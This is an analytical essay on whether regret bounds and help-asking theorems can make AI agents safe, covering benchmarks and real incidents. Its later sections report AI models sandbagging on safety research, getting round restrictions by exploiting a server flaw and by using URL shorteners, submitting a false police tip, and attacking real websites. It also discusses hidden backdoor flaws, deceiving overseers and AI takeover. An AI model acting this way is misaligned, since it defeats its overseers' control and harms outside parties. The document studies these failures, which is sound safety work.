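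Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments. Regret bounds compare a system with a class of hypotheses, but people care how it compares with the truth, so someone also has to show that the class contains a good hypothesis. Christiano agreed, and hopes to show this with two kinds of argument. Developers can test in advance whether a model manages certain concrete tasks, provided these don't get harder as models become more sophisticated. For other tasks, he would assume that machine learning can do something impactful in the world, which is a reasonable starting point for anyone worried about powerful AI. He would then argue that the tasks needed to do it safely are not much harder. But the evidence of safety then comes from these arguments, and the regret bound adds only that the learner won't do much worse than the best hypothesis in the class.

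A mentor's errors carry over in the same way and matter more as the number of decisions grows. Over ten million X-rays, the radiologist with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error has only about a 0.005% chance of never making one, and a system with no regret does no better. A hospital might accept this, because the system kills no more patients per X-ray than the radiologist would. Matching the mentor's error rate is much less reassuring if a single error could be a disaster for everyone.

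Theorists can respond by choosing a safe comparator. If the comparator never makes a serious mistake, regret equals total harm and the guarantee becomes absolute. The theorems about abstention assume realizability to get such a comparator, and Kosoy assumes a sane advisor that never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues suggest keeping AI away from tasks that nobody can perform safely. That works for X-rays but would exclude many of the tasks for which people want AI more capable than themselves.

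Zhu defends the plan's more modest goal of an assistant that doesn't try to cause a catastrophe. The assistant's subtle mistakes might still add up to one, but so might people's. It could also lead its operator to a terrible conclusion by accident, using only reasoning that the operator approves of. Zhu considers this a potentially severe problem, but no different in kind from the influence of a very clever human assistant.

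Even with a good comparator, the score may leave out something important. Taylor pointed out that Christiano's guarantees amount to maximizing an average score for single decisions, minus a penalty for the worst catastrophe in any situation. Many goals can't be expressed this way. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 programs of 1,000 characters each and gets 1,000 characters wrong in total, and that one wrong character stops a program from running. If all the errors are in one program, the other 999 run, but if there is one error in each program, none of them runs. The error rate per character is 0.1% in both cases.

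Christiano replied that he leaves such problems to the overseer, who could penalize the first mistake in a program more than later ones. Scoring whole programs would also fix this example, but Taylor expected the same problem with goals that depend on many programs at once. Christiano answered that any decision-maker faces similar difficulties, so they matter mainly if an unaligned competitor could handle them better.

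### Searching for a hidden flaw

Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, builds stronger AI systems in steps. A person works with many copies of the current AI, and this team trains a new AI that is more capable than a single copy but less capable than the team. The team must also find any harmful behaviour in the new AI. Wei Dai objected that the team's guarantee covers only its average performance, so the team could do well overall and still miss one obscure flaw.

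Christiano proposed making the search for flaws a large part of that average. In about half of its tasks, the team would try to find an input on which the current AI behaves harmfully. If the team succeeds at 99% of its tasks, it fails in at most 2% of these searches. A failed search does no harm in itself, and the team can try again. Christiano hopes this would turn an average-case guarantee for the team into a worst-case guarantee for the AI under test.

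Wei Dai then pointed out that if total regret is 1,000 below its proven limit, the learner can get the next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding that limit. Christiano accepted this and said that the team would need to run the search 1,001 times, which would probably be a tiny fraction of the training. For Hedge with 1,000 rules and a million rounds, the limit is 1,860 expected mistakes if one rule always finds the flaw. If 18,600 of those rounds are searches for the same flaw, the chance that every search fails is at most 10%.

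This calculation assumes that some rule in the class can find the flaw and that the learner suffers a loss whenever it misses the flaw. Both assumptions are doubtful for a flaw that someone hid deliberately. If an AI misbehaves only when it sees one particular 20-digit number, a billion random guesses have a one in 100 billion chance of finding that number. And when a search finds nothing, the team can't tell whether the AI is safe or the search was poor, so it has no error to learn from. Developers could train the team on flaws they planted themselves. The guarantee would then cover planted flaws, but flaws hidden by another AI might come from a very different distribution.

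Christiano conceded that the plan fails if no training method can produce an AI that the team can certify as safe. He also agreed that mistakes the system didn't make in training can appear after deployment, until people supply new data. Developers can't use up all the allowed regret before deployment, because they would have to find every possible mistake. Wei Dai worried that people would give feedback far too slowly for AI systems that think much faster than they do. Christiano thought that, if iterated amplification works, people would more likely than not have to answer only small questions, or none.

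Some of the theorems about mentors avoid the problem with averages. Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret goes to zero, and the Golden Handcuffs agent is never the first to cause certain events. But both results rely on a fixed rule for when the agent hands over control. The rule is part of the algorithm, so nobody has to check whether the agent will follow it.

### From the analysed algorithm to a trained network

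Deployed language models have no such built-in rule. Developers can train a model to ask for help, but the request is still an output of the same network, which may fail to produce it in exactly the situations where help is needed.

Yudkowsky argued that training on a loss function yields a system that mostly minimizes the loss, with odd exceptions that a powerful search can find. He compared this to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people with many other desires. He also thought deference would be especially hard to learn from labelled examples, because almost any detailed way of thinking tends to lead a more intelligent agent away from deference.

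Christiano replied, as in his low-stakes argument, that developers can retrain a network on the inputs it gets wrong. He worried more about a rare failure in which the AI dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it. He hoped to train models that stay very far from anything irreversible. Such a model could avoid disaster without reproducing human judgement exactly, because it wouldn't need to know precisely which actions are irreversible.

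The theory fits such networks only loosely. When Wei Dai asked Christiano which theorem he had in mind, Christiano mentioned Exp4, an algorithm for learners that see only the result of their own action. Over T rounds, with K possible outputs and N rules, its regret grows like √(TK ln N). A ten-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^40 possible versions, which makes K so large that the bound is useless for a model that writes text. Christiano called Exp4 a poor algorithm for this case and hoped that demonstrations would greatly reduce the need for trial and error. He also said developers wouldn't need a provable bound because they could check by experiment whether the learning worked. Wei Dai found this surprising and asked what would happen if the system met a harder case later.

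A network may also have doubts that it doesn't report. Under Christiano's plan, developers would train the AI to explain its actions, and would check some of the explanations at random and punish deception severely. Zhu admits there is no guarantee that the explanations match the AI's reasoning, but thinks honesty is probably the easiest way for it to earn reward. That depends on the checks. If overseers check 1% of actions and always recognize deception, the punishment must be more than 99 times as large as the gain from deception to deter it. If they recognize only 1% of the deceptions they check, it must be more than 9,999 times as large. Punishment of any size might not deter an AI that could escape the overseers' control.

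Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, but intends the approach as part of alignment training, which may continue after deployment, rather than as a monitor for catching hostile systems. The designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, which gives it a reason to ask. This answers the objection that a hostile agent would never ask, as long as training produces an agent that is uncertain and willing to say so.

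OpenAI's November report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), found that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of hidden grading items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, against about 16% when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026) reports that this gap emerged during reinforcement learning and almost vanished when OpenAI left out every run whose recorded reasoning contained ethical doubts. It also reports that OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety work.

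Astra seems to have had the kind of doubt that Plaut's approach relies on, but it often responded by doing less work instead of stating the doubt. The result doesn't test Plaut's method, which would train a model to ask for help in such cases. It does suggest that a model can fail to disclose its doubts without being hostile, and that ordinary training can make this failure worse. A training method that relies on asking for help has to prevent this, and the regret theorems don't provide a way to do so.

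### Whether theorists have solved an easier problem

Researchers need assumptions that make a proof possible, and they know which ones have worked before, so they may solve an easier problem than the one that matters for safety. Impossibility results offer a way to test this criticism. They can show that an assumption is more than a convenience because every learner fails without it or something similar.

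| Assumption | What happens without it | Is this exact form necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the possible labels | If an adversary tosses a coin for each label, every learner is wrong half the time on average | Finite Littlestone dimension is necessary in standard online learning, but a mentor and local generalization make thresholds learnable without it |
| Help or prior knowledge about irreversible actions | In Heaven or Hell, every learner has high regret in at least one world | No, because a mentor or a suitable prior can supply the knowledge |
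| Local generalization | In the worst case, catastrophe is almost certain unless the agent asks in a fixed share of rounds forever | No, because Bayesian agents can use a prior instead of a distance measure |
| Realizability, for learners that abstain | If the best rule errs on a share η of cases, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below order √η | An approximate version may be enough if η is tiny |
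| i.i.d. inputs, for an agent with no mentor and no limit on losses | If every input is far from anything familiar, regret can grow in proportion to T | Unknown, because this result doesn't rule out weaker conditions on the inputs |

The charge is therefore partly right. Theorists have good reason to assume something about labels, irreversible actions and similar situations, but they choose assumptions they can work with, such as a distance measure that the agent computes perfectly or a mentor who follows one fixed policy. If the mentor's answers changed at random, the agent could learn nothing from them, but no result shows that a guarantee is impossible when two radiologists occasionally disagree. The proof of the theorem about irreversible environments requires realizability, but another proof might not need it.

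The impossibility results are also about worst-case environments, which have far less structure than real medicine. An agent might do well in a hospital without satisfying any of the theorems' conditions, but it would then have no guarantee that covers every environment.

Within their own assumptions, however, the negative theorems apply to every possible learner, including neural networks. Without prior knowledge or help, neither Hedge nor a network trained by gradient descent can solve Heaven or Hell. The differences between neural networks and the algorithms studied therefore weaken the positive theorems much more than the negative ones.

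Sceptics can argue that the theorems assume most of the safety problem is already solved. To use the theorem about asking for help, developers would need a reliable detector of unfamiliar situations, a mentor who acts safely in them, and a network that follows the rule for asking. The theorem doesn't explain how to get any of these. Plaut warns against taking even standard conditions, such as finite VC dimension, for granted.

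### Theory as a guide

Plaut does not claim that the theorems prove practical systems safe, because real applications are usually too complicated for such proofs. Theory can still provide "conceptual signposts" for experiments and design, as long as the model captures the central difficulties and researchers justify each assumption carefully. One signpost is the rule of asking for help in unfamiliar situations. People could have thought of this rule without a theorem, but the mathematics adds conditions under which it works and others under which even a perfect mentor is not enough.

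UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar case for funding learning theory. It argues that a model with low training loss can still act unsafely when inputs shift, an adversary supplies the worst possible prompt, human oversight fails or a hidden optimizer emerges. Theory could help predict such failures, prove that some goals are impossible and suggest new algorithms, and so put alignment problems "in more tractable terms". A sceptic would ask whether the more tractable problems are still the original ones. The problem of irreversible actions seems to be, because Heaven or Hell isolates a real difficulty that most learning theory had assumed away. But none of these theorems yet offers a comparable model of a network that conceals its uncertainty.

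Guidance also takes time to use, and Christiano thinks there may be little left. "There is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," he said in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens in the world, with people no longer able to stop them. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) adds that he has no mathematical model behind his estimates and calls any figure a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that he would put the chance of a takeover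 at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could.

These estimates concern AI development as a whole, not learning theory specifically. Still, a takeover is the clearest example of a situation that Christiano's low-stakes argument for regret guarantees doesn't cover. His explanation of the danger also resembles the objection about trained networks. Christiano and Wiblin say current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalize cheating. A regret bound doesn't protect against unnoticed cheating, because a successful cheat has a low measured loss.

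Plaut has suggested that longer timelines would give theoretical models time to produce results, while shorter ones would favour work on making language models cautious. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. BetaKit reported in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026) that he puts the plan's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

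## Do trained systems notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help?

All the guarantees that involve a mentor or abstention require the learner to recognize when it should not act alone. In the theorems, the learner does this with an exact calculation, such as measuring the distance to the nearest stored example or checking whether hypotheses disagree. Trained networks have no such calculation built in, and several groups have tested how well they recognize these situations without one.

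### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character jumps over gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning ends up collecting it about 95% of the time. If researchers then move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the right-hand wall as skilfully as before. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. "Get the coin" and "reach the wall" both fit the training data, so the agent can't work out which one its designers meant and should ask them.

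Czempin and colleagues (2026), whose results Plaut reports, gave the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent either followed its trained policy or asked for help. Once it asked, the mentor played the rest of the level. The agent learned nothing from the mentor's play, so the experiment tested only the decision to ask. As a baseline, the researchers decided at random at the start of each level whether to call the mentor.

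Two simple methods did best. In one, the system asks for help whenever its network's most likely action has a probability below some threshold. In the other, it asks at random, with the same small probability at every step. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than the baseline. These included an ensemble, which measures disagreement among several networks, and SVDD, which draws a boundary around the training data. Even the best methods had only moderate success. Average scores ranged from roughly 8.2 to 9.6, so the methods were hard to tell apart.

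Plaut suspects that the elaborate detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than the changes researchers usually test them on. Preliminary experiments in 2024 point to another reason. Methods based on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had made mistakes, and the internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. The network could earn its reward in training without looking at the coin, so it never learned to track it. If we measured the distance between situations by that internal state, a level with the coin in the middle would look just like the training levels, and local generalization would fail.

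Asking at random at every step works better than asking at random once per level because the per-step rule calls the mentor mainly in levels that take a long time. With a 0.2% chance of asking at each step, the agent has a 10% chance of asking in a level that it finishes in 50 steps, and a 63% chance in one where it is still playing after 500. In effect, the rule treats a long time in a level as a sign that the agent probably needs help.

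This works only because running to the wall does no harm. Suppose that touching the wall were deadly and that the agent reached it in 50 steps. The agent would have a 90% chance of dying before it asked for help. To have a 99% chance of asking in time, it would need to ask with a probability of about 9% per step, and it would then call the mentor in nearly every ordinary level too. Plaut suggests testing a version of the game in which the wrong goal is deadly. Only a method that notices the changed coin before the agent acts could succeed there while asking at a reasonable rate.

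Agents that operate a computer can also get help late. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system in which a weaker agent hands over to a stronger one based on certain statistical scores. In all three of its case studies, the weaker agent was already failing to make progress before the handover. In one, it was trying to make the fonts in some text boxes uniform and kept returning to a macro window that did not respond, and the stronger agent then tried a different approach. Three chosen examples can't show how common this is, but in them, as with the per-step rule in CoinRun, the signal to get help comes from failure, which is too late if the first failure is the catastrophe.

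### What a language model's confidence is worth

The confidence threshold did well in CoinRun. Language models also assign a probability to each word or letter they produce, and Plaut and two co-authors (2025) tested whether these probabilities reflect real uncertainty. They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, told them to reply with a single letter, and used the probability of that letter as the measure of confidence.

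Confidence can be informative in two ways. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Its confidence predicts correctness if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, even if the confidence values are inaccurate. Earlier work had found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated and become more so as they become more capable. Models with further training for chat are poorly calibrated, and Plaut and colleagues found that the more capable ones are no better calibrated. But confidence predicted correctness in both kinds of model, and did so better in more capable ones, so chat training seems to distort the information in a model's confidence without removing it.

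How much this helps depends on how the agent uses its confidence. Plaut imagines a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. A rule that asks for help below 0.85 would work perfectly. But suppose a wrong answer is four times as bad as asking for help, and the model treats its confidence as its probability of being right. It would then ask only when its confidence is below 0.75, so it would never ask, even though it is always wrong when its confidence is 0.8.

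*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a rule of this second kind. A weaker model keeps updating the probability that it will eventually succeed, based on the uncertainty of its output, and defers to a stronger model when deferring has the higher expected value. The regret bound depends on how well calibrated these probabilities are, and in simulations the rule failed when calibration was poor. The paper leaves open whether the signals from current models are good enough. The results for chat models give reason to doubt that they are, because most agents in use are built on such models.

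Developers can avoid relying on calibration by setting the threshold from labelled examples, but the threshold is then fitted to the questions in those examples. Suppose right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and wrong answers 0.8, and the threshold is 0.85. If unfamiliar questions raise those confidences to 0.95 and 0.87, every wrong answer passes. The method therefore relies on new questions being like the old ones, which is the assumption we wanted to drop. Giving single-letter answers is also very different from an agent's work, where an early mistake can change everything that follows.

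### Permission to quit

An agent that has nobody to ask for help can still quit. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), in another study that Plaut summarizes, tested quitting on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which a language model uses tools over several steps. Another language model gives each run separate scores for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Twelve models did every task under a standard prompt and two variations. The first variation allowed the model to quit at any time. The second required it to quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions, or when it needed more information to act safely.

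The short addition raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The detailed one raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Gemini, Claude and GPT models had a larger average safety gain (0.64) than open-weight ones, though some of them also lost more helpfulness. An agent that followed the detailed prompt literally would quit almost everything, since it can rarely rule out every bad consequence. The small loss in helpfulness suggests that the models applied the prompt with some judgement.

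The study lacks a control prompt that includes a reminder to be careful but doesn't mention quitting. The detailed prompt includes both, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the safety reminder from that of the option to quit. Plaut plans to add this control. The result also comes from a single benchmark.

An average gain of 0.40 could mean that two fifths of the tasks each improved by one point, or that two tasks in fifteen went from 0 to 3 while the rest stayed the same. The difference hardly matters for ordinary errors, but if an error could be catastrophic, we would want to know how many runs still scored 0.

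### Coding tasks with missing information

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI, ran a larger test of whether agents ask for help in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* They started from tasks that leading models can usually solve, half in software engineering and half requiring an SQL database query, and removed or obscured information that the agent needs. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 of these "blockers", or about four each. Of the blockers, 42% are missing values, such as the time limit for "quick pit stops", 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions.

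The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions at any time. This colleague is a language model that reveals the missing information only if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Most blockers become visible only after the agent starts work. In the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to rely on the task description.

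Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything, because the harmonic mean of precision and recall stays low if either one is low. Suppose an agent faces five blockers and asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant and each resolves a different blocker. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

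The researchers tested four models under two main conditions: with all the information supplied, and with some information missing but the option to ask for it. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three tries.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
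| GPT-5.4-Pro | SQL | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% |

(For the software tasks, the published Ask-F1 scores are up to four points below the harmonic mean of the published recall and precision.)

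The drop is so large partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task. If it has an independent 62% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in only 15% of tries. Over three independent tries, it has a 38% chance of finding all four at least once, which happens to equal Claude's score on the SQL tasks. Real blockers and tries are not independent, but the calculation shows how a moderate success rate on single decisions can become a low one on whole tasks.

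Every model had recall below 40% on the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues think models know so much about common engineering practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution instead of treating it as a gap. An agent with more experience may therefore be worse at noticing when a particular customer wants something else.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Elfeki and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs. In the SQL tasks, such beliefs accounted for 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures, and the option to ask changed little because they seldom noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked broad or poorly aimed questions on the SQL tasks but used the answers well.

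In 45% of Claude's failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, by contrast, its written reasoning included an acknowledgment that it was stuck, but it submitted its work anyway. This is not necessarily deliberate concealment, since the doubt was visible in the reasoning, but it has much the same effect on a user who sees only the finished work.

In the theorems, a learner that notices an unfamiliar situation automatically asks for help. But Claude could notice a problem and still carry on, so a better detector would help the GPT models much more than it would help Claude.

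HiL-Bench measures something slightly different from what the theorems require, because a familiar kind of task can be missing a definition and a new kind of task can come with complete instructions. Every task in the benchmark also contains blockers, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would interrupt people with questions on tasks that need none.

### How far training and instructions help

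Asking improves with training. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, on 120 tasks in one domain. Each relevant question added 0.3 to the model's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Even without the end-of-task reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant.

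On 30 new tasks, the trained model found more blockers, asked more precise questions and solved more tasks. Training on SQL tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about when to ask, not only a list of typical gaps. With 30 test tasks, however, one task changes the share solved by more than three percentage points. The training also relied on a list of blockers that people had put into the tasks. Nobody has such a list for the gaps in real work, just as Christiano's team would have no list of the flaws another AI had hidden.

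Instructions can also help a great deal, depending on the product. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the test with complete coding tools, which add their own instructions and controls to a model. By default, the tools rarely asked questions. Some strongly discourage questions once the agent has started to write code, or prevent them altogether. The researchers then added a guide on when to ask, stronger instructions and a separate tool for questions.

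OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%. The decisive change was telling it that it had to ask questions or it would fail, and its average number of questions per run rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15%. A rule against inferring answers from the existing code helped it more than demands that it ask, raising its success rate by a relative 22%. The same rule did not help Codex, which was already asking about as much as it could.

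Codex improved without any change to the model, so GPT-5.5 must already have been able to find many of these blockers. But the new instructions also implied that there were blockers to find, and in deployment nobody knows in advance which tasks are missing information. Even with the best instructions, every tool performed well below its level with full information, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents can't yet be relied on to bring up blockers.

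These tests cover models available by May. Evidence on later models comes mainly from incidents, along with OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra often did less work on safety research without mentioning its doubts.

### Outside monitors and busy mentors

If an agent can't tell when it needs help, a separate monitor might decide for it. In November, *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described a monitor that watches for simple warning signs, such as a failed tool call that repeats an earlier action. A single sign is weak evidence, so the monitor accumulates evidence like a gambler who bets at every step that a sign will appear.

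Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit, and that in a run that needs no help, each step has at most a 10% chance of showing a sign. We can choose the bet so that the gambler's money grows 3.57-fold when a sign appears and shrinks to 71% otherwise. In such a run the money doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. If the first three steps all show signs, it reaches about 46 units, and the monitor steps in.

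The guarantee requires past and future runs of the same type to be exchangeable, a weaker condition than i.i.d. Chen and colleagues state that this requirement rules out systematic distribution shift. The monitor's guarantee therefore covers familiar kinds of failure but not an agent in unfamiliar situations, where we most want it.

Ministral 3 8B, a small coding model used to test the monitor, succeeded in 18.3% of its runs. The monitor reduced the amount of text the model processed and produced by 34%, and the success rate among the runs it let finish rose to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no help. Given these rates, it must have stopped only about 30% of the failing runs, which is useful for saving money but much too low for preventing disasters.

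Someone must also be free to answer. The mentor in the theorems replies at once, however many agents are running. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies what happens when several agents wait for the same person, such as two coding agents that stop for input at the same time. Finding the best policy becomes exponentially harder as the number of tasks grows. Giving an agent more work that it can do independently can also make it ask sooner and increase the demand on the person. If ten agents each ask 4.7 questions, like the improved version of Codex, and each answer takes five minutes, the person spends almost four hours answering questions for one round of tasks.

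Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents, and that people may respond too slowly. An agent should therefore do nothing, or follow a cautious fallback policy, until help arrives. For high-stakes work, Plaut would rather not deploy agents that people can't at least partly supervise, but expects commercial pressure to deploy them anyway.

### Claude's workarounds

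Recent incidents show what agents do when they meet an obstacle on the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used URL shorteners to evade a limit on its web-reading tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

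Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview had to run a scientific analysis with a university's public online tool, but the tool returned only an error message. The model searched the site and found a script that would return any file on the server. It used the script to copy files, including the script's own code, then found a flaw in that code and exploited it to run its calculation. In another, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used URL shorteners to get around a limit on address length that Anthropic had set to protect against injection attacks.

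The model noticed the obstacle in both cases, since it took deliberate steps to get around it, but it did not treat the obstacle as a reason to stop or ask. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar weakness in HiL-Bench, where it often recognized that it was stuck and went ahead anyway. The consequences were different in these two cases, because going ahead meant acting on other people's computers.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning. If training rewards a workaround by mistake, the model learns it and may use it elsewhere. The company also says that in many cases the instructions were ambiguous or impossible to follow, which makes these cases real-life versions of the blockers in HiL-Bench. The incidents show that the failure occurs, but we can't work out how common it is without knowing how often Claude stopped when it should have.

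In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police request for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

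The instructions didn't cover this case, just as clear tabletops don't show whether a coffee robot may break a vase. A police form looks much like the many web forms that an agent can fill in harmlessly, so a distance measure based on the page's appearance would have classified the situation as familiar. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that, in a separate run, the same model submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step, so clearer instructions would not always have been enough.

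Sometimes the model is given wrong information about its situation. Anthropic had earlier disclosed more serious incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. A detector that compares the current input with past simulations may find nothing unusual here, because the important difference, the internet connection, is not part of the input.

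### When feedback comes late

Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police had not noticed the tip themselves because it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. The cybersecurity incidents also went unnoticed, the earliest since April, and Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered them until 23 July.

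Standard online learning assumes that the learner finds out about a mistake before the next round. Suppose instead that an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and feedback takes 72 days. The agent makes 72,000 more decisions before it can learn from the first one. With 1,000 rules, the halving algorithm normally makes at most nine mistakes, but with this delay it can repeat each of them about 72,000 times, making roughly 650,000 mistakes in total.

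Christiano's low-stakes argument allows for some delay, but not this much. If k decisions pass before the system learns from an output, his target is meaningful only over more than k² decisions, even with a constant factor of 1. Here k is 72,000, so k² is about 5.2 billion, which would take 14,000 years at 1,000 decisions a day. With the same 72-day delay, an agent that made only one decision a day would still need 14 years.

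If training rewards successful workarounds, a no-regret learner will keep getting better at working around restrictions. This problem differs from late feedback, which is at least correct when it arrives, because training promptly rewards behavior that it should penalize.

Anthropic's response relies more on preventing mistakes than on learning from them. ANI reports that the company has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. This is a form of abstention that people impose from outside. The company is also correcting training environments that reward workarounds, and it has built tools that detect and block unsafe web actions. In tests, these tools blocked all the reported cases. Since Anthropic already knew about those cases, the tests provide little evidence of whether the tools would block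 a new kind of workaround.

Late feedback is less of a problem for the theorems about asking a mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the mentor's actions, which it sees as soon as it asks, so a 72-day delay in news of harm would not affect its learning. Such an agent would have asked the mentor about the police form on 18 July, provided that the form counted as unfamiliar by the agent's measure of distance.

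## How strong the bounds are at realistic sizes

Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't have to wait for news of harm, but its guarantee becomes strong only as the number of rounds T grows. If it needs more rounds than any system will run, it has no practical value. We can check this by putting numbers into the formulas.

The theorems give only the order of each bound, so we ignore constant factors except where we name them. We also set the remaining quantities (the dimension d of the policy class, σ, μ₀, the generalization constant L and the diameter D) to 1 at first, which is mostly generous to the bounds. An algorithm with a weak upper bound may still perform well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

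### A billion decisions with a mentor

Let T be 10^9, which is one decision per second for 32 years. With one input dimension (n = 1), the regret bound contains the factor T^(−1/3) = 0.001, and the agent makes random queries in T^(−1/6) = 3% of rounds. With ten dimensions, the regret factor is T^(−1/21) = 0.37, and the agent makes random queries in T^(−1/42) = 61% of rounds.

The regret bound also includes log T, which is about 20.7. This raises the two regret figures to 0.02 and 7.7. With regret of 0.02, the agent keeps 98% of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe, and with 7.7 it keeps 0.04%. A bound of 7.7 is useless as a limit on the added probability of catastrophe, because no probability exceeds 1.

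| Dimensions | Regret factor | Factor × log T | Guaranteed share of the mentor's chance | Random queries | Rounds until the factor is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 98% | 3% | 10^6 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.33 | 72% | 13% | 10^10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 13% | 32% | 10^18 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 7.7 | 0.04% | 61% | 10^42 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 19 | practically 0 | 95% | 10^402 |

For the last column, T^(1/(2n+1)) has to reach 100, so in ten dimensions T must be 100^21 = 10^42. A machine that had made a billion decisions per second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^26. For the factor times log T to fall to 0.01, we need about 10^91 rounds.

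The bound gets worse as the dimension grows because each mistake can add more risk, even though the theorem allows fewer mistakes. Over a billion rounds in one dimension, it allows about 21,000 mistakes, each adding at most one in a million to the risk. In ten dimensions it allows only about 56, but each can add up to 14 percentage points, because the agent now treats any input within 0.14 of a stored example as familiar.

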